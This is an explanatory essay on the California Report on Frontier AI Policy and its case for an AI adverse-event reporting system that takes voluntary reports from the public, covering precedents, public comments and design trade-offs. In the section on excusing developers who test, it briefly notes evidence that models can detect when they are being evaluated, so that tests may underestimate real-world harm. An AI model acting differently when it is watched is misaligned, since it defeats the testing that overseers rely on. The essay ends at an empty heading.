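# The California Report on Frontier AI Policy and its case for letting the public report AI harms

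## Where the proposal came from

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, sets out eight principles for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One principle concerns adverse events, which are harms or other damaging, unintended outcomes that occur when a product is in use. The paper recommends that government run a system for collecting reports of these events. Reporting would be mandatory for developers, the companies that build the models, and voluntary for downstream users, the people and organisations that use a model or a product built on it after release. *The California Report* does not argue for or against any particular bill.

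### A veto and a request for evidence

The report grew out of a failed bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the California legislature passed in August 2024. The bill set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Developers of models that met it, and the companies supplying the computing power, would have had to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. These harms included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and the bill would have made developers liable for them in some form, according to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it.

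Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill determined which models to regulate. It selected them by size and cost, so a large system doing basic tasks would have faced strict standards while a smaller, specialised and possibly more dangerous model escaped them. Its standards did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

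Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's primary author, called the veto a setback for the oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. At the same time, the state announced that it would bring together experts to help develop "workable guardrails".

Newsom asked three people to lead that work: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group). Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, and the report's short citation uses their names. Thirteen more people wrote, edited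 or analysed feedback, and five senior scholars advised. All took part in a personal capacity, so the report does not commit Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie to anything. The Working Group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2025.

Newsom's veto message did not mention incident reporting, but a governor who wants rules to follow the actual risks of AI in use needs some way to find out what happens in use. The Working Group thought the existing evidence was thin. Bommasani and colleagues considered the evidence well established for some harms, such as scams and biased outputs, but growing and unclear for others, such as AI-enabled biological attacks, where experts drew very different conclusions from it. They therefore looked for policies that would generate evidence, including adverse event reporting, public disclosure by developers, and access for outside researchers.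 They endorsed no bill, but lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech, thought the findings could inform the 2025 legislative session, which later produced SB 53, California's present law on frontier models.

### The four design choices

An adverse event reporting system is a permanent channel through which an authority collects and analyses reports of adverse events. Specialists call this kind of monitoring passive because the authority mostly waits for reports and does not go out to inspect. Reports may come from companies, users, victims or anyone else who knows of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for them: preventing a repeat of the same harm, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work, and estimating risks for insurers. Medical regulators call this mechanism "adverse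 event reporting", while transport regulators more often call it "incident reporting".

According to Bommasani and colleagues, anyone who sets up such a system has to decide which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the results. Two long-standing American systems show how much these choices can differ. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run jointly, gathers reports of possible side effects after vaccination. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, gathers confidential reports about aviation safety.

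*Which events count.* VAERS accepts reports of health problems that follow a vaccination, and a report does not establish that the vaccine caused the problem. The aviation system accepts reports of hazardous situations as well as unsafe occurrences, so a near miss in which nobody was hurt is still recorded. For AI, nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might do damage, which is a reason to define reportable events broadly, for example as any event involving material harm to life, property or financial interests. But in other fields, overly broad criteria have sometimes led to important reports being lost among trivial ones. The Working Group therefore proposed starting with a tightly defined set of harms, reviewing incoming reports often, and widening the criteria as evidence came in. California's legislature has taken a similar approach to the state's data breach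 notification law, amending it several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

Decisions about what information a report contains cover its format, the amount of supporting detail, and whether reporters must identify themselves publicly. The Working Group suggested that the amount of detail could rise with the severity of the incident. In aviation, pilots who admit a mistake may fear a penalty, so NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential and reporters receive limited immunity from enforcement.

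*Who must or may report.* Usually businesses must report, while users and the public may report but don't have to. VAERS is close to this pattern. Anyone can file a report, including a patient or a parent, while federal law places reporting duties on health-care providers and vaccine manufacturers. The aviation system is wholly voluntary, and its reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone crews. These are mostly trained insiders, so the system is a weaker precedent than VAERS for taking reports from the general public. Operators must separately report significant accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The Working Group's own example of a hybrid system, in which some parties must report and others may, was the web portal of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports.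 The group also cautioned that an agency accepting reports from more parties has to weigh the reliability of those reports against the staff needed to process them.

The recipients of a reporting system's results could include enforcement agencies, agencies with no enforcement powers, other companies in the industry, and the public. In the aviation system, NASA collects the reports and has no power to punish pilots. In VAERS, one of the two agencies that collect the reports, the Food and Drug Administration, also regulates vaccines. For AI, the Working Group wanted reports to go to whichever agencies already had authority and expertise in the field where the harm occurred. It was willing to keep reports confidential to protect proprietary information, and suggested that agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers.

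"Public reporting" can mean that members of the public submit reports or that an authority publishes them. A government could do either without the other. This proposal concerns reports submitted by the public.

Three contributors to the report soon refined the scheme in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025), which kept the four choices and added two: the deadline for reporting, and the penalties and protections that encourage compliance. These additions fill a gap, because a reporting duty with no deadline or penalty is hard to distinguish from a voluntary one. Both additions have counterparts in cybersecurity, where a 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

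### Earlier proposals

Several members of the Working Group had already been developing the idea of applying such a system to AI for about two years. In 2023 Neel Guha and ten colleagues published *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay in the *George Washington Law Review*. Six of the eleven, including Bommasani and Cuéllar, later put their names to the California report. The essay examined four popular ways of regulating AI: disclosure, in which companies reveal facts about their systems; registration, in which they add those systems to an official list; licensing, in which they need permission to operate; and auditing, in which someone inspects them. Gailmard and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the essay, summarise its criticism as a frequent mismatch between the harms regulators want to address and what the proposed tool can achieve.

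Adverse event reporting appealed to these scholars partly because a regulator can start collecting reports before anyone has agreed on what a licence should require or what an auditor should measure, and can use the reports to settle those questions later. Bommasani and colleagues cite the essay when they call reporting a critical first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation with data. But the essay was not the main source for the idea of letting users report. Gailmard and colleagues describe its model as one of mandated disclosures of adverse events, which relies mainly on those with a legal duty to report.

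The next proposal mentioned users more explicitly. In November 2023, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body that advised the President, issued a recommendation titled *Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting*. Its members came from universities, unions, civil society and companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. In a summary in its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee asked the federal government to pilot a system through which "developers, deployers, and users" could report harmful events after release. (Deployers are organisations that use AI systems in their own products or services.) The summary's wording allows all three groups to report but does not require any of them to do so. The Working Group later added an obligation for developers.

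The Working Group acknowledged that it based its account of the benefits of reporting on the committee's recommendation, and disclosed in a footnote that some of the report's authors had also written that earlier document. Daniel E. Ho, a Stanford law professor, sat on the committee, co-wrote the Guha essay and served as a senior adviser on the report. The agreement between the three texts is therefore weaker support for the idea than it looks, because it partly reflects the same people making the same case to different audiences.

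A more independent argument came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) divided reporting into three kinds, while the Working Group later used two. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to report, usually under clear guidelines and to an agency or professional body. Citizen reporting is similar, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. Dixon and Frase wanted all three, with an easily accessible channel for the public.

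Dixon and Frase reached this position by surveying existing systems for reporting AI harms. They found only two databases that actively tried to collect AI incidents of every kind, and both relied on members of the public to submit media reports. The one with more reports, the AI Incident Database, held 2,813 reports of 547 separate incidents in September 2023. The two databases classified harm differently, which made them hard to compare, and nobody knew how many incidents were missing from both. Abroad, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had proposed reporting duties for companies but no reporting channel for the public. Of the places surveyed, only China had rules that provided for public complaints, and those rules focused on illegal activity.

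The numbers in the paper mostly support the mandatory part of the hybrid. New York's compulsory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the same state. The comparison is loose because the Joint Commission's system covered only events ending in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which may explain some of the gap. For reports from the public, Dixon and Frase's best example is the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Drivers can report problems with their vehicles through its website, and the agency uses those complaints to detect defects, open investigations and start recalls. It also orders manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving. The Working Group later proposed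 roughly the same combination for AI.

Bommasani and colleagues cite Dixon and Frase in support of their hybrid model but did not follow them on scope. Dixon and Frase had criticised the federal committee for concentrating on the most concrete and severe events, such as deaths, substantial injuries and risks to national security. They argued that this focus leaves out intangible harms like discriminatory decisions, which are common and can be just as serious. They also doubted the committee's plan to send reports to existing regulators, because a general-purpose technology will cause some harms that no regulator covers. The Working Group still chose to start narrowly and use existing regulators. It partly addressed the gaps in their coverage by advising agencies to use the reports to find out where new authority was needed.

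There was also disagreement over who should build the system. The advisory committee and Dixon and Frase had both directed their proposals to the federal government. Dixon and Frase warned that relying on state initiatives would probably yield uneven data. They had in mind hospital reporting, where more than half the states had based compulsory schemes on one national list of serious events but then altered the list or applied it in different ways. But Congress had still not passed a bill with adverse event reporting for AI when Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025. The Working Group, which was advising California's governor, proposed the idea at the state level and advised officials to consolidate reports wherever separate schemes overlapped.

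## The argument for taking reports from users

The Working Group never set out its case for user reports in one place. The reasoning runs through three sections of *The California Report*, on historical cases, transparency and adverse events. Put in order, it comes to six premises:

1. Some harms from AI appear only after release, and no safety policy will prevent all of them.
2. Government needs evidence about those harms before it can aim rules at the right ones.
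3. Developers know things about the risks of their models that they do not disclose.
4. Developers do not know everything that happens once other people are using their models.
5. Users see some of what developers miss, can recognise it as a harm, and will report it.
6. A government office can turn these reports into usable evidence at a reasonable cost.

The conclusion is that government should require reports from developers and invite them from users. The fifth premise matters most for the public's role but gets the least attention. Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology, but they use this to argue for publishing more information, not for collecting reports.

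The third and fourth premises describe different problems, though they are easy to confuse because both concern information asymmetry, where one party knows much more about a risk than another. One problem is that the developer has information the government lacks, and the other is that neither of them has the information.

### What developers hide and what they cannot see

The main historical evidence concerns companies that hid what they knew. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. In 1954 the companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. After they lobbied against anything stronger, the first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception and led to a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200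 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

The oil industry's record is similar. In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The Working Group concluded from this that governments should not depend on a company's own account of its risks, though it did not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

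Neither case is a strong argument for taking reports from users. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so a smoker in 1955 could not have known whether cigarettes had caused a particular tumour, and a motorist could not have reported damage to the climate. Compulsory disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and independent research would have helped far more, and the Working Group recommended versions of all three for AI. If a developer's private tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, ordinary users would have no way of finding out.

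An exception is a concealed problem whose effects people notice quickly. Suppose a company knew that its chatbot sometimes encouraged self-harm and left this out of its mandatory reports. Families could still report it themselves. User reports would then serve as a check on developer reports, even though the developer already had the information.

The fourth premise makes a stronger case for taking reports from users, because even a legal duty to report cannot make developers disclose what they don't know. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully understand such a new and quickly adopted technology by themselves, especially its harms. Other companies build products on a model and use them in ways its developer never sees. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Even a company that hosts its own model usually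 sees only the conversation, so it can have a record of a chatbot's bad medical advice without knowing whether anyone followed it.

The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 15% on the downstream impact of their models, the lowest score of any area, compared with 31% on how they reduce risks. The 15% doesn't directly support the premise that developers lack information about downstream impact, because the index measures disclosure. A company with detailed records of how people use its model would score just as badly as a company with no records if neither published anything. Some developers can clearly learn a good deal about how their models are used. Anthropic, for example, has published data showing that people use its Claude models mostly for software development and technical writing. The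 low score therefore supports the claim that developers withhold information at least as well as the claim that they lack it.

Users' knowledge is limited too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people may use an application without knowing that a model powers it. A person whose job application is rejected by a screening tool may not know that AI was involved, and the tool's user is the employer, not the applicant. Taken literally, a channel open only to "downstream users" would exclude the applicant, but the citizen reporting that Dixon and Frase proposed would cover them.

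Outside researchers, who look for flaws deliberately, also find things that developers miss. The Working Group wanted a system for passing their findings to everyone who might need to act, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the same infrastructure could probably carry information on adverse events. This would avoid the need to build two systems, and it could make both kinds of report more useful. Researchers typically find a reproducible flaw but no victim, while users experience a harm with little idea of its cause. An agency that received both kinds of report might be able to trace a cluster of complaints to a flaw it already knew about. It would still have to handle the two kinds differently, since a researcher's finding may need to stay secret until developers have fixed the flaw.

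### Benefits, costs and principles

The Working Group claimed four benefits for adverse event reporting. Regulators can learn about unexpected harms without listing them all in advance. Companies can fix problems before they lead to expensive failures. Government and industry can coordinate better if they work from the same standardised information. And the system costs relatively little, because nobody has to file anything until something goes wrong.

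User reports matter most for the first of these, because coordination and early repairs depend more on what developers send and receive. The claim of low cost is the weakest, at least for a system open to the public. An agency can receive reports cheaply, but someone has to read and investigate them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. By comparison, the US AI Safety Institute's budget for 2024 was $10 million, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

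The Working Group identified three challenges: deciding which events to report, getting people to report them, and finding staff and money for this work. Its four guiding principles restate the design it had chosen, which starts with narrow criteria, requires reports only from developers, sends them to agencies with the relevant expertise, and uses existing legal powers first.

### How well people report

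Under-reporting, the failure of many real events to reach a reporting system, is the best documented of the three problems. Bommasani and colleagues say that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, and cite Bailey, Peddie and colleagues (2016), *Adverse drug event reporting systems*. That review compared the information that reporting systems collect, and does not show how many events go unreported. It found 108 systems with 1,782 different data fields between them, which made their data hard to combine or compare. For AI, this is a good reason to agree on a standard form before several states and agencies design their own.

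A systematic review by Hazell and a colleague, cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, found that as many as 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Even severe reactions were often missed. Of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. These figures mainly reflect reporting by health professionals, who know that reporting systems exist. A 2017 research review by Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, found that most patients did not know this, and that others were confused about how to report. Those who did report mainly wanted to spare other patients the same suffering.

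Members of the public may need different incentives to report than professionals do. The Working Group cited a 2021 study by Gao and colleagues of voluntary safety reports and accidents in commercial aviation, along with NASA's case for confidential reporting. It concluded that reporting may work better when reporters share an interest in reducing the risk, or when they get legal protection. Immunity from punishment matters to a pilot but means little to a member of the public who has done nothing wrong. A visible button and a short form would probably do more to encourage chatbot users to report.

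Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about the reliability of the reports, citing a 2014 study by Kenneth Getz and colleagues of MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reporting programme for drugs and medical devices. The next year, Getz's research centre at Tufts University published a further analysis of 10.2 million MedWatch records from 2005 to 2010. More than two-thirds of the reports gave no dose and 90% had no lot number, according to Brennan (2015), in *Tufts CSDD Raises Questions over Adverse Event Reporting in US*. The missing details were largely the fault of professionals and companies rather than consumers, because the records came from the forms for health-care providers and manufacturers, and the FDA did not launch its consumer form until 2013.

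Direct comparisons are fairly favorable to reports from the public. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, examined 847,039 reports that the FDA received in 2013 and 2014. It counted a report as reasonably complete if the report gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. Among serious reports, 85% of those sent directly by patients and health workers met this standard, compared with 49.4% of those from manufacturers, according to the trade publication Pharmafile. The direct reports were a small minority, about 29,000 in all, according to Prescrire's *Pharmacovigilance* (2015).

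That study combined patients and health workers, so the health workers might account for the good result. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions by Consumers* separates the two groups, using databases from two high-income countries. Health workers more often gave age, sex and how the patient took the drug, but overall the two groups' reports were about equally complete. Both were more complete than reports that arrived through drug companies. However, few consumers reported directly.

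*The Honolulu Liver Disease Cluster at the Medical Center*, about a group of liver-injury cases, is less favourable to user reporting. It attributes the poor quality of the MedWatch reports to the qualifications of the people who sent them. Consumers filed 53 of the 114 reports, but health professionals filed another 53, so consumers alone cannot explain the poor quality.

Complete reports can still be wrong about the cause, and the analogy with medicine is least reassuring here. In the Tufts analysis, 60% of health professionals said it was often too difficult to tell whether a drug had caused an event. An AI user may not know which model was behind a product, let alone whether it malfunctioned. Gailmard and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, saying that reports are only useful if the people filing them can tell that a reportable event has happened. They suggest asking more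 of reporters who have more technical skill or better access to the model's output.

### Narrow criteria and unforeseen harms

Starting with narrow criteria conflicts with the aim of finding harms nobody predicted, because a list drawn up in advance will leave them out.

Part of the conflict goes away if the criteria limit which outcomes qualify but allow any cause. A rule that covers every death would include a death with a completely new cause, but it would miss a new kind of harm, such as a slow growth in emotional dependence on chatbots or a pattern of small biased decisions that no individual would think worth reporting. The Working Group proposed reviewing the criteria often, but an agency that reviews only the reports it has accepted will not learn much about those it told people not to send.

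Gailmard and colleagues offer a better answer by setting different criteria for different reporters. They would limit mandatory reporting at first to severe, narrowly defined events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and let voluntary reports cover less severe harms. Companies would then know exactly what the law required of them, and the public could still report things that did not fit an existing category. As a precedent, they cite the FDA's Sentinel Initiative for monitoring medical products, which began with narrow criteria and expanded as its infrastructure matured. They also acknowledge that a focus on severe events should not make existing problems like bias seem less important.

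The drawback of a broad voluntary tier is the number of reports it produces. In an invented example, an agency receives 20,000 reports in a year, 100 of them serious, and each takes half an hour to read. Reading them all takes 10,000 staff hours, the work of five or six full-time employees. An automatic filter then removes 90% of the 19,900 less serious reports, but it also removes 20 of the serious ones. The remaining 2,070 reports, 80 of them serious, take 1,035 hours to read.

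The agency has saved nearly 90% of the work but missed 20 of the 100 serious reports. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which 20 it missed. Suppose the 100 reports came from five separate problems, with 20 reports each. If the filter missed reports at random, about 16 would remain for each problem, and the agency would probably still notice all five. But a filter built from past cases is likely to be worst at recognising new ones, so it could miss all 20 reports about the one problem nobody had seen before.

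Staff could also read a random tenth of the rejected reports, about 1,800 of them. This would add some 900 hours, keeping the total under 2,000, and give staff roughly an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 lost reports and so learning that the filter had a fault. These estimates weaken the argument for restricting what the public can send, though narrow criteria may still be necessary for developers, whose reports may be longer and need proper investigation.

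### Excusing developers who test

A second conflict concerns testing before release. To encourage it, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer who tests a model sufficiently and publishes a summary of the results could be exempt from mandatory reporting. But the argument's first premise is that some harms appear only after release. The report also describes evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests may underestimate the harm the models would do in real use.

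Exempting developers who test their models well from reporting harms has some merit. Testing is expensive, and the exemption would reward it at no upfront cost to the state. Users could still report harms from an exempt developer's models, but the agency would lack the developer's own account of what went wrong, which it would need to investigate. The exemption would also depend on tests that, by the report's own reasoning, cannot find everything. Gailmard and colleagues treat testing and reporting as two parts of one process, in which failures after release show developers what to test for next. A developer that had tested well could reasonably get a shorter form for minor incidents, but it is hard to see why it should be excused from reporting serious ones.

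### From single reports to a pattern

User reports do not show how common a harm is. The number of reports equals the number of people who use a product, multiplied by the share of them it harms and the share of those harmed who send a report, and an agency sees only the total.

Suppose two chatbots each attract 60 reports of the same harm in a month. The first has one million users and the second has ten million. If one in 20 harmed users reports in both cases, each chatbot has harmed 1,200 people, and the first harms users at ten times the rate of the second. But if the first chatbot has been in the news and one in five of its harmed users reports, it has harmed only 300 people, and its rate is two and a half times that of the second. Drug-safety researchers call this effect stimulated reporting, in which a public warning or a lawsuit prompts a wave of new reports.

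A low reporting rate therefore does not invalidate a comparison between two products if the rate is the same for both, because it cancels out. Unequal rates are a bigger problem because they can create a apparent difference between products, or between groups of users, where none exists. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers how to combine individual reports. Gailmard and colleagues cite it among the detailed studies of reporting after release. Inioluwa Deborah Raji also helped to write the California report.

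The missing numbers matter more for some uses of the reports than for others. A few well-described cases may be enough to alert an agency to a new kind of harm. In medicine, RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators, investigated individual cases and found serious drug reactions that clinical trials and passive reporting had missed. But estimating risks for insurers, one of the uses listed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, requires rates, which can't be calculated without the number of users.

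Gailmard and colleagues consider usage statistics essential for judging how significant an incident is. Only developers and the companies that host their models have these figures. In its discussion of transparency, the Working Group suggested that hosting companies could publish periodic reports on model adoption, but it did not make usage figures part of the reporting system. Without them, an agency could not tell whether a product drew many reports because it was dangerous or because it was popular.

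## The draft, the public comments and the reception

The Working Group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. Twenty-four reviewers had already read it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan and the former homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano. Eleven of the 24 worked at Berkeley or Stanford, where two of the three co-leads also work.

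The draft very probably already included the hybrid model, because Bommasani and colleagues do not mention adopting it in their list of the substantive changes they later made to each section. There is also direct evidence that the draft included compulsory reports, since an advocacy group, the Transparency Coalition, counted the required reporting of adverse events among its highlights that same week in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*.

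### Three weeks for comments

In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) said it might hold workshops and remote sessions and take written comments. Bommasani and colleagues describe only an online form. It had five optional questions about the value of the draft's sections, the main factors affecting AI governance in California, topics on which scientists disagree, ways to use AI for Californians' benefit, and further reading. None was about who should be able to report a harm, or how.

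The Working Group received more than 60 submissions. The vast majority came from academia, industry and civil society, each of which sent at least 25% of the total. Respondents could also describe themselves as government or "other", but the form had no category for ordinary users of AI. The people the proposal would invite to report harms probably had little say in it, except through organisations that spoke for them.

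The Working Group promised not to publish or attribute any response, and summarised them by theme. It left out the support that the draft's main sections received, "for brevity", so nobody outside the group can tell how many respondents favoured adverse event reporting, let alone reports from users. Its summary of the criticism is more useful:

- Several respondents objected that the draft did not precisely define terms such as "adverse event", "incident", "harm" and "unacceptable behavior", or explain the reporting process in detail.
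- Some saw practical obstacles to a statewide database.
- Some raised the costs to those who would have to report.
- Others suggested more participatory ways of collecting reports, which would gather as much data as possible with little burden on companies, partly by working with existing projects.

Other commenters questioned whether California had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that any meaningful oversight was possible. Expertise matters more for harm reporting than for most of the other proposals, because a report is of little use unless someone competent reads it, while a company can publish a safety policy without much help from the state.

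Some respondents also disputed the comparison with tobacco and oil companies. They said AI companies are more cooperative, since they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and release model weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, disagreed in its comment. It argued that voluntary commitments are unstable because commercial incentives change, and that some companies had already become less open under competitive pressure. The scores CDT cited give some support to both sides. Major developers met an average of 37 out of 100 transparency criteria in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, a large improvement that still left a lot undisclosed.

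### Who should report

The strongest published support for user reports came from the Greenlining Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on economic opportunity for communities of colour. It argued that users experience adverse events first-hand and that consumers "must serve as reporting entities". It also argued that leaving them out would make developers much slower to find and correct faults, because testing cannot cover every real-world situation.

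Because people may not know AI was involved, Greenlining also wanted developers to tell them when they are interacting with a model, whether a chatbot or a system that makes decisions about them, and to include instructions for reporting an adverse event.

Reports would then go to a state database, and the state would be responsible for finding patterns in them. Greenlining gave the example of a Black woman who receives inaccurate or harmful advice from a mental health chatbot. The developer could learn very little from her report alone, but many similar reports might show that the training data lacked suitable material on Black women's mental health. The developer might then have to train the model further before anyone used it for such sensitive purposes.

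The example makes a good case for collecting reports centrally, but an agency could find this pattern only if the form asked for the reporter's race and sex, and if the agency knew roughly how many Black women used the chatbot. Asking for such details alongside an account of someone's mental health would require strong privacy protection and might deter people from reporting. Greenlining's letter discusses none of this and offers no data for its claim that excluding consumers would slow developers down. To argue for consulting communities before release, Greenlining cited a 2023 exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON, where hackers, researchers and members of civil society quickly found significant vulnerabilities in several models. The exercise is weaker evidence for the value of user reports, because the participants were looking for faults and most users are not.

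Two industry groups addressed the question from the developers' side. ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, asked for policies ensuring that adverse events are "timely reported to relevant oversight bodies" for investigation and correction. This clearly supports reporting, but it is one line in a long list of principles, many of them written with health care in mind. The association did not say who should file the reports and did not mention users.

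The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, took no position on adverse event reporting, but its *Feedback on the Draft Report* called the actual risk from downstream use the "biggest unknown". The same model can summarise a restaurant menu or a patient's symptoms, with very different consequences if it makes a mistake. The Alliance wanted each participant to manage the risks it understands best, and opposed any approach that would make developers micromanage what others do with their models.

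Developers could be required to report incidents they already know about without micromanagement, but a duty to look for incidents in other companies' products might require it, and could be impossible to fulfil for an open-weight model. Bommasani and colleagues write that those who report "must be equipped to monitor for the reportable event", but they do not say how much searching a developer would have to do.

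### Other ways to find harms

In its formal comment, *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, the Transparency Coalition asked why mandatory reporting should cover only adverse events, and suggested "random sampling of deployed AI systems" as a protection. It did not explain how the sampling would work. Presumably an agency or auditor would examine a random selection of a system's outputs, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

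Sampling and user reports find different kinds of harm. Suppose people have ten million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and one in 100,000 leads to serious harm. That is 100 harmed users, and if one in 20 of them reports it, the agency receives five reports. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including any of the 100. Now suppose that bias makes a hiring tool wrongly reject one applicant in 100. A sample of 10,000 decisions would contain about 100 of these cases, while the applicants might report none. Sampling would also show how common the problem was, if the people checking the sample could recognise it. But it would cost more, and someone would have to read private conversations.

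CDT was "optimistic about the draft report's emphasis on adverse event reporting", but also asked for researchers to have access to data on how people use AI. It said this access was necessary for a fully rigorous analysis of AI risks and that companies could share key information without compromising users' privacy. The letter does not mention reports from users, though usage data would help an agency interpret them.

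Staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, submitted three sets of comments in a personal capacity, covering liability and insurance, whistleblowers, and how to decide which models a law applies to. None of the key takeaways in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) concerns adverse event reporting. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) comes closest, proposing a government hotline or office to receive disclosures from whistleblowers. This would serve employees who know what a company is hiding, so it would complement a reporting channel for users but could not replace one.

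Bullock and Arnold wanted an office because they thought that protecting whistleblowers might matter less than making sure the government does something with what they disclose. They expected that, by default, there would be no clear chain of command for processing the information, passing it securely to decision-makers or acting on it. The same reasoning applies to user reports. The Working Group's final text kept a general sentence about giving whistleblowers a clear process but did not add the hotline.

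### What the Working Group changed

Bommasani and colleagues report three changes to the section on adverse events. They put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition. They warned that dealing with several reporting schemes causes reporting fatigue, and advised officials to consolidate reports. They also added a sentence in a footnote about the immunity that encourages people to report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the footnote wrongly connects the immunity with the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not run that system.

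The first two changes partly address the concern about costs. A company would have fewer kinds of event to report and, ideally, fewer places to report them. Fewer reports would also make a statewide database easier to run. But the final section on reporting doesn't name a California agency to run the database or estimate what it would cost the state.

The complaint about definitions remains largely unanswered. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "a tightly defined set of harms" without saying which harms belong in it. Even their broader test of material harm is vague. If someone loses $300 by following a chatbot's bad tax advice, the report gives no way to decide whether the loss is material or whether such losses belong on the initial list. The Working Group was writing principles for legislators, not a bill, so it had some reason to leave the details to them. Still, advice to start narrowly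 settles little until someone chooses the harms, and that choice would affect companies, users and agencies.

The greater emphasis on a narrow definition also fits poorly with the requests for broader participation, because tight criteria could exclude the minor experiences that Greenlining wanted the state to combine. None of the three changes made it easier for the public to report harms. The final text recommends user-friendly forms, but the Working Group does not list this as a response to the comments.

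Starting with narrow criteria would do less damage if they could easily be expanded later. But Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *scoping and definitions comments*, warned that California's AI laws would probably lack any mechanism for updating their definitions unless somebody pressed for one. They noted that the final version of SB 1047 provided little more than an adjustment for inflation. They recommended regular reviews, a named body with the expertise to make updates, and a statement of purpose to stop that body from extending the law too far. Arnold and Bernardo were writing about which models a law should cover, but a list of reportable harms can become outdated in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers "could also consider" giving agencies authority to expand the criteria, which is weaker than the firm recommendation Arnold and Bernardo wanted for thresholds.

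Arnold and Bernardo also suggested that a law could exempt a model from certain requirements if, after months of use, it had not materially contributed to a particular risk. This is a better basis for an exemption than the Working Group's idea of excusing developers who test their models thoroughly before release, because it depends on what happened in use. It would also give the state a reason to collect reports from users, which could provide evidence against an undeserved exemption.

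The Working Group added a passage to the final report on how requiring companies to disclose information could conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. CDT had warned of this problem and pointed to recent court rulings against California, and the new passage cites its guide to the subject. Compulsory incident reports from developers might face a similar challenge, but voluntary reports from users would not, because they involve no compelled speech.

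### Reactions to the report as a whole

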